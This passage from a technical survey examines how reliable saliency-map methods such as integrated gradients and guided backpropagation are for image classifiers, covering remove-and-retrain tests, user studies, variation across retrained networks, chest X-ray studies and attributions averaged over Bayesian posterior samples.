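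*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of networks with and without a hidden cue, and argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting such a cue.

In a more extreme comparison from the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues made maps of clothing images with two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. For guided backpropagation, the two sets of maps had an SSIM of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.51. For integrated gradients, the SSIM was 0.69 but the rank correlation was about zero. So guided backpropagation maps can be substantially similar even when one of the networks wasn't trained on clothing.

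### Setting the weights by hand

Training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which studies Grad-CAM and related methods, reduces this doubt by pasting simple shapes onto crowded cartoon scenes that are unrelated to the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further with a fully synthetic setting, but acknowledges that this setting may look primitive next to real data and networks.

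Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, applied the idea to real molecules by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms. Integrated gradients generally did well, but in some molecules it gave credit to an atom that had no effect on the output. Because the researchers knew every weight, they could trace this error to the path between the baseline and the molecule.

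A two-input function shows how this happens. Let each input be 1 if an atom is present and 0 if it is absent, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2)

The output equals x₁ for all four combinations of present and absent atoms, so the second atom never affects it. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, and the output rises from 0 to 1 as α goes from 1/3 to 2/3. The gradient there is (2, 1), so the attributions are (2/3, 1/3). The second atom gets a third of the credit because it helps push the sum over the threshold while the first atom is only partly present, which is impossible in a real molecule.

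A network that computes x₁ makes the same predictions for real molecules, but its attributions are (1, 0). Matuszek and colleagues built such a pair of networks. Integrated gradients marked the right atoms for one network but spread attribution to their neighbours for the other. Implementation invariance allows this because the two networks give different outputs for the impossible molecules along the path. Matuszek and colleagues do not say how often such errors occur in trained networks.

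### Removing pixels and retraining

Insertion and deletion scores need no planted cue and work on any trained network, but they rely on the network's response to damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them. A steep fall in a deletion test may likewise be due to the damage rather than the importance of the missing pixels.

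Deletion also gives the wrong answer when either of two pixels is enough to produce the output. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is bright, and both are bright, removing the first changes nothing, so the test rates that pixel as useless. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the results also depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the score of the predicted class or the true class.

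Hooker and colleagues' answer is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They computed a map for every training and test image and set the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the highest attributions to the average colour. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy on altered test images. Accuracy should fall sharply if the pixels with the highest attributions were the important ones. They repeated the training five times for each method and fraction.

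They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. A ranking that put the useless inputs first looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

On photographs, they compared the attribution methods with random removal and with an edge detector. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, in per cent, so lower is better:

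| Images (accuracy when intact) | Pixels removed | Random | Edge detector | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (76.7) | 10% | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| | 50% | 69.1 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| | 90% | 63.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Birds (66.7) | 10% | 60.1 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 58.5 |
| | 50% | 51.1 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 55.5 |
| | 90% | 38.1 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
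| Food (84.5) | 10% | 80.7 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 80.1 |
| | 50% | 75.8 | 78.9 | 83.8 | 77.3 |
| | 90% | 68.4 | 69.6 | 80.9 | 75.7 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest always reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues report the same for guided backpropagation at every fraction of pixels removed, but their figures show that removing its top 10% reduced accuracy slightly more than random removal on all three datasets. At larger fractions, it reduced accuracy less.

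Much of the "worse than random" result comes from how the pixels were ranked. The ranking used signed attributions, so the pixels with the most negative values were removed last, although strong evidence against a class can be as important as evidence for it. Squaring the attributions before ranking removes the signs, and with that change both methods did slightly better than random. The signs may also explain why, in the bird results for guided backpropagation, accuracy was higher with 90% of the pixels removed than with 50%. In a guided map, strongly positive and strongly negative attributions can lie side by side along the same edge, so the last 10% of the pixels may still outline the bird.

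Averaging the squared attributions over 15 noisy copies of each image had a far larger effect. With 90% of the pixels removed from the bird photographs, accuracy fell to 14.9% for integrated gradients and 5.2% for guided backpropagation. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients outperformed the plain version in faithfulness tests on a network with a planted cue.

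Some of that gain may come from the shape of the maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that using the averaged maps removed whole objects, while using the single maps removed scattered pixels. A new network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this test persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAD, a later test designed to avoid the problems of filling in a fixed colour. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), for example, smoothing the maps from the paper's own method was enough to bring their score level with the best on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. In the same experiment, accuracy did not drop for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone.

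The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map marks the outline of a bird, filling those pixels with one colour leaves a bird-shaped line, and the new network can learn to classify the image from that line. Removing random pixels leaves no such outline, so a map can score worse than random because it found the object.

A deeper objection is that the test replaces the network under study. The earlier networks A and B, with logits 2x₁ and 2x₂, illustrate this for data in which the two pixels are always equal. A correct map of A marks only the first pixel. If we remove that pixel everywhere and retrain, the new network uses the second and is just as accurate, so a correct map fails the test. Zhou and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant, and test several fractions because accuracy should drop sharply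 once the last redundant copy is gone. But that drop would show which pixels carry information in the data, even if the original network didn't use them, so remove-and-retrain is closer to a test of whether a map is true to the data than of whether it is true to the model.

The work involved limits the test's use in practice, since Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets. Later studies have often used CIFAR-10 instead. One of them, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), found that integrated gradients did poorly there and remarked that satisfying axioms had not helped it. Kim and colleagues still used the test in 2026 to compare variants of integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation now appears more as a control than as a competing method. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), which compares 15 methods on ImageNet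 classifiers, lists it under "sanity checks".

### Whether people can spot a faulty network

A correct map is of little use to a developer who can't tell from it that something is wrong. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. None of the maps came from guided backpropagation.

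Participants who saw integrated gradients maps gave a median rating of 3 both to a sound network and to one that relied on planted backgrounds. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median fell from 4 for the sound network to 2 for the faulty one. For all three methods, most participants said that the faulty network's maps did not mark what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels much more firmly, giving it a median of 1 with integrated gradients, but mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map.

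In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues warned half of the 200 participants about possible hidden cues. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method tested. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a network that relied on such a cue a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned, while people who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it had received the warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which tests the network for concepts that the user names in advance.

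Both studies used dog breeds, where many people can judge the predictions for themselves. It is unclear whether people would rely more on the maps in a task they know nothing about.

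## Running or training the same network again

A difference between two networks' maps can point to a hidden cue only if it is larger than the usual difference between networks trained in the same way. Before measuring that usual difference, one has to rule out changes that can occur without retraining.

### What can change in a fixed network

Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are deterministic. Given the same weights, image and output, and for integrated gradients the same baseline and steps, they return the same map every time. The error from using too few steps also repeats exactly, so two identical maps do not show that the integral is accurate. If a fixed network's map changes between runs, the user or the software has added randomness.

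Random baselines can change a map a lot. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel the weight 1, the pixel's value is 0.8, and the baseline is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The attribution is 0.8 minus the baseline, so it has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging over 100 baselines reduces the standard deviation to 0.03. The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the image has a similar effect. At the kink of ReLU(x), each noisy copy has a gradient of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average over 50 copies has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Anyone comparing networks can largely avoid this random variation by using the same draws for all of them.

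Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero and scales up the others. Software normally switches it off after training. If it stays on, each run produces a map from a network with a different random set of neurons removed. Suppose dropout removes each neuron with a probability of one half. An attribution that is the sum of equal contributions from 100 neurons then varies by about 10% between runs, while one that depends on a single neuron is either zero or twice its usual size. Some researchers leave dropout on deliberately to approximate draws from a posterior.

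In training mode, batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. A neuron's value of 3 becomes 2 in a batch with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but −1 in a batch with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. A ReLU that follows would pass the first value and block the second, so the map of an image would depend on which other images were in the batch. In evaluation mode the layer uses stored averages instead, so the other images don't affect the map.

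Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In an ordinary network, these differences are usually far too small to see. They matter mainly when the value entering a ReLU is almost zero, because a tiny change can then switch the ReLU on or off and make the gradient jump.

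### Thirty networks of one design

Retraining has a much larger effect. Woerl and colleagues measured it for VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that they used at 128 by 128 pixels. For each combination of design and dataset, they trained 30 networks that differed only in their random initial weights and in random choices during training, such as batch order. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette had accuracies within two percentage points of each other, so there was little reason to prefer one network's map to another's based on accuracy.

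For each image, they computed the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of every pixel's attribution over the 30 maps. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole image:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖ = √(Σᵢ μᵢ²) / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²)

Suppose half of all training runs end in network A, with the gradient (2, 0), and half in network B, with the gradient (0, 2). Across runs, each pixel's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1. With five interchangeable pixels, if each run relies on only one of them, the ratio falls to 0.5.

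The table gives the average ratio for several methods. SmoothGrad here means integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
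| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, lower layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Integrated gradients had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the input gradient in all six settings, but the ratio never reached 1. A ratio of 0.70 means the noise is about 1.4 times as large as the signal. Smoothing helped on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, although Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images to test smoothing and a tenth of the validation images to test integrated gradients.

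The multiplier in integrated gradients, which inflates SSIM, has little effect on this ratio. It scales a pixel's mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so it only changes how much weight each pixel has in the total. Taking absolute values has a much larger effect. If every attribution is random noise around zero, the ratio is close to 0 with signs and about 1.3 without them, because the values can no longer cancel. Grad-CAM usually discards negative values, so part of its lead may come from this rather than from better agreement between networks.

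Woerl and colleagues also compared maps of four images by SSIM, which ranked the methods in a similar order. For a photograph of a golf ball, the gradients of two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas. They picked such examples by hand, so these show how much two maps can differ but not how much they usually do. The ratio varied between classes but was unrelated to how well the network predicted the image.

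### Depth, width and the starting weights

Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks of each design on Fashion MNIST to see which network properties matter. The designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, with or without ReLUs and max-pooling.

The signal-to-noise ratio grew roughly with the square root of the network's width, as it would if a wide layer averaged over many partly independent paths. Deeper networks had a lower ratio, which fits the earlier finding that gradients look more like white noise as depth increases. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered the ratio sharply. The simplest linear networks gave by far the best results. Their training problem is convex, so it has no separate minima in which different runs could end.

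When a group of ResNet18 networks all started from the same weights, the signal-to-noise ratio of their maps was 0.83, compared with 0.69 when the starting weights varied. Sharing the starting weights reduced the noise relative to the signal by only about a sixth, so the random choices made during training are enough to produce substantially different maps.

Other changes to the training mattered little. A different type of normalisation gave a ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.69, and replacing ReLUs with softplus in VGG19 did not change the overall result. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave 0.79, against 0.59 in the main experiment. Woerl and colleagues consider these values similar. If a difference that large doesn't matter, the smaller gain from fixing the starting weights is also uncertain.

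### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of several networks reduces the noise. If n attributions are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n, while the mean stays the same.

Averaging the maps from 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. For integrated gradients on ResNet18 and Imagenette, the ratio rises from 0.70 to about 3.8. Halving the remaining noise would take four times as many networks.

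The same calculation gives 30 unrelated noise maps a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, rather than 0, because their average is not exactly zero. SHAP's ratio of 0.25 with VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is not far above that.

Because integrated gradients is linear, the average of the networks' maps is exactly the map of a larger model that averages their logits. A developer can use the averaged map to explain that larger model, but not to explain one of the networks on its own, because the average may mark pixels that this network ignores.

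### Retrained networks in medical imaging

Woerl and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, mentioning only that its treatment of negative signals already seems to weaken the link between map and training. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested it on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 for each of two tasks, detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and detecting pneumonia.

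The two InceptionV3 networks performed about equally well. Their areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, were 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax, and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues compared signed maps by SSIM and treated 0.5 as the dividing line between similar and dissimilar:

| Maps compared | Integrated gradients: pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Guided backpropagation: pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
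|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, two trained InceptionV3 networks | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Same image, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Same image, trained and fully random InceptionV3 | 0.306 | 0.230 | 0.355 | 0.234 |
| Different images, one trained InceptionV3 | 0.239 | 0.212 | 0.359 | 0.299 |

In the pneumonia results for guided backpropagation, two trained networks gave similar maps of the same X-ray, but a trained and a random network did not, so the image alone can't explain the agreement. Both trained networks started from ImageNet weights, with only the final layer new, so they probably kept similar early filters. Arun and colleagues' randomisation test also suggests that the early filters matter. When they randomised InceptionV3 from the top layer down, the similarity of the guided maps fell below the level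 for maps of different images only once they reached the lowest layer. The agreement may therefore reflect the shared starting point more than anything the networks learned about pneumonia.

Maps could also agree between networks without locating the disease. For both methods, maps from the trained pneumonia network matched the boxes drawn around the disease no better than maps from a random network.

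XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, was the most repeatable method in the study. For pneumothorax, its maps from two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.643, but its maps from a trained and a random network were even more similar, with an SSIM of 0.814. Someone choosing a method by repeatability alone would have picked XRAI despite this similarity.

Arun and colleagues also used a stricter benchmark, the agreement between two networks trained to outline collapsed lungs, which was 0.976. Saliency methods are at a disadvantage in this comparison because both outlining networks are trained to reproduce the same target, whereas a classifier's training doesn't specify what its map should look like.

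Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, found even less agreement for photographs of the eye. They trained five networks of each of four designs to detect glaucoma, each network on a different four fifths of the training images. They divided each photograph into seven areas, computed the share of the most strongly marked pixels in each area, and compared networks by rank correlation. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations between networks of the same design were mostly between 0 and 0.25. Correlations between trained and random networks also reached about 0.25, so by this measure some retrained networks agreed with each other hardly more than with an untrained one. Networks agreed more for ResNet50 and Xception, where some correlations exceeded 0.5.

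These figures include integrated gradients but not guided backpropagation, which Sigut and colleagues dropped after a label randomisation test. When they retrained the networks with half of the labels changed, the guided backpropagation maps for ResNet50 and Xception stayed similar, with correlations of up to 0.75. This insensitivity could have made guided backpropagation look like one of the best methods in a test of repeatability.

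Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, asked whether a simple classifier could tell which of two networks had produced a map. The networks had the same design and differed in their random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. If the classifier is right with probability M, the consistency of the two networks is

C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

and the final score averages this over all pairs of networks. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For integrated gradients, the score was 0 for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 0.17 for a DenseNet121 that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. SHAP scored 0.07 and 0.33 on the same networks.

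Two networks' maps could score 0 and still be nearly identical. If one network always gave a corner pixel slightly more attribution than the other did, and the maps were otherwise the same, a classifier could in principle tell them apart every time. Watson and colleagues chose the measure to detect small differences, so it shows that training has a detectable effect on the maps, but not that the maps look different. Their example pictures do show differences in the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

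The most consistent model was a support vector machine, whose training problem is convex. It scored 0.94 with SHAP, but its accuracy on MNIST was 94%, compared with 99% for the convolutional network. Combining networks helped only a little, and a group of three DenseNets scored 0.34, about the same as single ones.

Another chest X-ray study, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, measured how much the peaks of saliency maps overlapped with regions that experts had marked. The overlap varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their initial weights. The result of evaluating a saliency method on a single trained network may therefore depend partly on that network's initial weights.

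### Why retraining changes the map

Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data equally well, and the starting weights influence which one the network reaches. For example, a linear model might have the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so both weights change by the same amount. Training can therefore correct their sum but leaves their difference at its starting value.

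Suppose the labels require the two weights to sum to 2. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (1.2, 0.8), and one that starts at (−0.4, 0.4) ends at (0.6, 1.4). The two models give the same output for every training image, but their input gradients differ because they still depend on the random starting weights. A small penalty on large weights would make every run end at the same point, because the sum of squares is smallest at (1, 1). Runs also end at the same point in the convex problems where Woerl and colleagues, and Watson and colleagues, found their most consistent maps.

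Depth can magnify the initial difference. Suppose each pixel's weight is the product of two numbers, as in a network with two layers, so that the logit is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. The growth rate of a₁ depends on b₁, and that of b₁ depends on a₁, so a product that starts larger grows faster. If a₁ and b₁ start at 0.1, and a₂ and b₂ at 0.02, the products start at 0.01 and 0.0004. With small training steps, their ratio stays at 25 to 1 as both grow, and they end at about 1.92 and 0.08. A single layer that started with the weights 0.01 and 0.0004 would end at about 1.005 and 0.995. With two layers, a tiny initial difference can therefore produce a network close to A, and a different start would produce one close to B. This may be one reason why deeper networks had noisier maps in Woerl and colleagues' experiment, even without ReLUs.

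In photographs, the interchangeable features are larger than pixels. A church may have a tower, a cross and arched windows, and a network that recognises two of these may be as accurate as one that recognises all three. Woerl and colleagues think part of the variation they saw came from networks focusing on different features of the same class. They also generated images that strongly activated a class. Images made with the averaged gradients of 20 networks appeared to show the class's typical features more completely than images made with the gradients of one.

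Training also constrains a network's outputs much more than its gradients. For one Imagenette photograph, the training loss depends on ten logits, while the gradient of a single logit has 49,152 entries. Other training images fix some of these entries indirectly, but the loss doesn't measure how the logit responds to changes that never occur in real photographs. Integrated gradients also depends on the network's outputs for images between the baseline and the photograph, which have no labels. Because of completeness, two networks with the same logits for the photograph and the baseline have the same total attribution, but they can divide it differently among the pixels.

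Watson and colleagues compared the layers of MNIST networks trained from different seeds and found that the final layers were very similar, while the convolutional layers differed a lot. Similar final layers go with similar predictions, but the maps depend on all the layers, including the convolutional ones.

### Error or real difference

Watson and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the networks, not the saliency methods. They tested the explanations with two standard quality measures, infidelity and sensitivity to small changes in the image, and found that both correlated only weakly with consistency. This is limited evidence because the measures might be poor. Integrated gradients has a stronger argument in implementation invariance, which means that two networks' maps can differ only if their functions differ somewhere between the baseline and the image, apart from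 numerical error and points where the gradient is undefined.

That difference may still not matter to the user, for instance if it affects only half-darkened photographs that nobody will ever classify. The user can check by covering a region that only one of the two maps highlights and running both networks again. Covering the first pixel lowers A's logit and leaves B's unchanged, so the difference between their maps is real. If neither logit changes, the maps may differ because of unrealistic images along the path. This test has the same weakness as other tests that remove pixels.

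This argument does not apply to guided backpropagation, which lacks implementation invariance, so its maps can differ between networks that compute the same function. The maps also depend little on the later layers, so they can be similar even when those layers differ.

How stable a network appears also depends on the method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared maps from an early and a late stage of training, using 2,430 chest X-rays that three networks classified correctly at both stages. With the LayerCAM method, the marked areas overlapped most for InceptionV3, at 0.78, compared with 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap of the two, at 0.69 compared with 0.64. The paper did not test integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, but the reversal is a reason not to call a network's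 reasoning stable based on one method.

A map can correctly show what one network relies on and still be incomplete for someone who wants to learn about a disease. Sigut and colleagues make this point about glaucoma. If several areas of the eye carry the same information, networks may rely on different areas, and a good method should then produce different maps.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves the same limit for rankings of correlated features, which cannot be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining unless they allow ties.

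The paper's experiments mainly use SHAP on tabular data, and 68% of the 77 datasets it surveyed had unstable rankings. That percentage does not apply to images, but the proof does because it requires only two acceptable networks that rank a pair of pixels in opposite orders.

The paper's remedy is to average over many models and report a tie where no clear order emerges. If the attributions of two features differ by Δ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ between models, the recommended number of models is

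M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

If the differences are normally distributed, this leaves a 5% chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order. If the gap is half the standard deviation, a single model gets the order wrong 31% of the time, and using 11 models reduces that to 5%. If the features are exactly interchangeable, the gap is zero and no number of models will settle the order.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) applies a similar idea to predictions. It found that attributions varied substantially between models that differed only in minor random choices during training. Its method takes a vote among several models and gives no answer unless the majority is statistically significant. For example, with ten models and a test that treats each vote as a coin toss, nine votes to one would be significant at the 5% level, but eight to two would not. On seven datasets, retrained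 groups of ten models agreed on every test input except those on which they abstained, in most cases 1 to 5% of the inputs. The attributions also became more consistent, although the method guarantees consistency only for the predictions.

Pooling over images is another way to gain stability. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divide images into regions, rank the regions by attribution in each image, and combine the rankings over a whole test set. They correlate the combined rankings of different models, such as one that diagnoses a disease and one that recognises the patient's sex, and report that the correlations are stable across random seeds. This method can show that a diagnostic model tends to use the same regions as the model for sex, but it does not explain any one patient's diagnosis.

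Averaging removes only the differences between networks. Woerl and colleagues point out that their averages still depend on the chosen network design and training settings. If all 30 networks have learned to recognise a hospital tag, the tag will stand out in the averaged map with a high signal-to-noise ratio, even though it gives no information about the disease.

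## Drawing networks from a posterior

Training 30 networks to see how their maps differ takes 30 times the work of training one. Bayesian methods offer other ways to obtain model samples, some of which need only a single trained network. They treat the weights W as uncertain and describe the uncertainty by the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data D:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) × p(W) / p(D)

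The prior p(W) is the distribution over weights assumed before training, and p(D | W) measures how well the weights predict the training labels. For a fixed image and saliency method, each set of weights gives exactly one map, so a distribution over weights gives a distribution over maps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) sampled this distribution of maps by drawing weights many times and computing the map for each draw.

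The posterior for the model with the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose two pixels are equal in every training image, is an example of such a distribution. Suppose the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the training data fix the sum of the weights at about 2. The data do not constrain the difference between the weights, so it stays as uncertain as it was before training. In the posterior, each weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. At the image (1, 1) with a black baseline, the integrated gradients attributions are the weights themselves, so they vary a lot from draw to draw, although the logit is always about 2.

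### How the methods draw weights

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a deep network, because p(D) is an integral over all possible weights. The studies of saliency maps therefore approximate it.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network, measures how steeply the posterior falls off around its weights, and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature. Flipout is one of several methods that learn a normal distribution for each weight during training, balancing the fit to the data against the distance from the prior. Its contribution is to let different images in a training batch use different random weights, which makes training more stable.

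Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and treats each pass as a draw from the posterior. DropConnect does the same but removes individual weights instead of neurons. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting weights, like the retrained networks of the previous section. Researchers often treat its members as draws from a posterior, although the method isn't derived from one. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also covers approximations of ensembles that need less compute, methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer, and methods that model it in a single pass.

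The methods can disagree widely even on the two-pixel model. Suppose there are 100 training images, all equal to (1, 1), and the labels contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the resulting standard deviations at the image (1, 1):

| Method | One pixel's attribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Laplace, with correlations between weights | 0.71 | 0.10 |
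| Independent normal weights, as usual with Flipout | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| DropConnect at a rate of one half, applied to the weights (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with standard deviation 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |

The approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent that one is high whenever the other is low, and it makes both nearly certain. With DropConnect, the spread depends on the chosen rate and would be the same with a million training images. The ensemble's spread comes from the starting weights, because training corrects only their sum. These numbers don't apply to real networks, which are not linear, but the example shows that the spread of a set of maps depends partly on the method used to draw the weights. A comparison of two saliency methods should therefore use the same draws for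 both.

The accuracy of the estimated spread also depends on the number of draws. If the attributions are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten maps is typically off by about 24%, and one estimated from 100 maps by about 7%. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 draws were enough for a rough picture of the uncertainty.

### The mean map

Bykov and colleagues proved that, for integrated gradients, the mean of the maps is the map of the mean network. Here the mean network is the function f̄ that averages the outputs of all the sampled networks. For T networks f₁, …, f_T with the same baseline, the proof takes one line, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, and the same holds for the integral:

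IGᵢ(x; f̄) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (1/T) Σₜ ∂fₜ/∂xᵢ dα = (1/T) Σₜ IGᵢ(x; fₜ)

The gradients are taken along the line from baseline to image, as before. This is the linearity axiom applied to an average.

With a continuous posterior, the average runs over infinitely many networks, some of which may have a kink at a given image. For any single ReLU network, the images that lie on a kink have zero volume. Bykov and colleagues change the order of integration over images and weights to show that the images at which a non-zero share of the networks has a kink also have zero volume. The theorem therefore holds for almost every image. It also applies to the plain gradient and gradient times input.

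The result saves memory because averaging the maps requires holding only one sampled network at a time, whereas explaining the mean network directly would require holding all of them at once.

The mean network averages the outputs of the networks drawn from the posterior, and its output can differ from that of a single network with the mean weights. Suppose a two-layer model computes b × (a × x), and the posterior gives equal probability to (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both draws output x, so the mean network also outputs x, and its attribution at x = 1 is 1. The mean weights are (0, 0), which give an output and an attribution of 0. Ensembles usually average class probabilities. To explain a mean probability, one has to compute each network's map from its probability, not its logit, and then average the maps.

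No such theorem holds for guided backpropagation. For example, at x = 1, the guided rule passes the signal of 1 in the network ReLU(x) and blocks the signal of −0.5 in the network −0.5 ReLU(x), so the attributions are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The mean of the two functions is 0.25 ReLU(x), and its guided attribution is 0.25 if a single neuron computes it.

The mean of 0.5 is still the guided map of a model that runs both networks side by side and averages their logits, 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.25 ReLU(x). The same holds for any set of networks, because multiplying the signal by a positive number multiplies the guided map by the same number. But the averaged map describes only one way of computing the mean function, and another way can give a different map.

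### What the variance of the maps explains

A map of standard deviations marks the pixels whose attributions differ most between draws. These pixels may not be the ones that make the prediction uncertain.

By completeness, the integrated gradients attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, so

variance of F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(IGᵢ, IGⱼ)

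In the exact posterior of the two-pixel model, each attribution has a variance of about 0.5, and the covariance between the two is about −0.5. The variance of their sum is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5, or about 0. A map of the variances alone would show that both attributions are very uncertain, but not that the logit is almost certain.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, use the variances alone as an "uncertainty attribution", following a method by Bley and colleagues. They note that the method is valid only if the attributions are linear in the prediction and add up to it, conditions that integrated gradients satisfies. Guided backpropagation satisfies neither, so the variance of its maps has no fixed relation to the variance of the prediction.

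Schiller and colleagues compared combinations of sampling and attribution methods on wine-quality data and MNIST. DropConnect did better than dropout on most of their eight metrics, but the metrics agreed little with one another. One metric rewards results that repeat under different random seeds, and a method can score well on it by ignoring the network.

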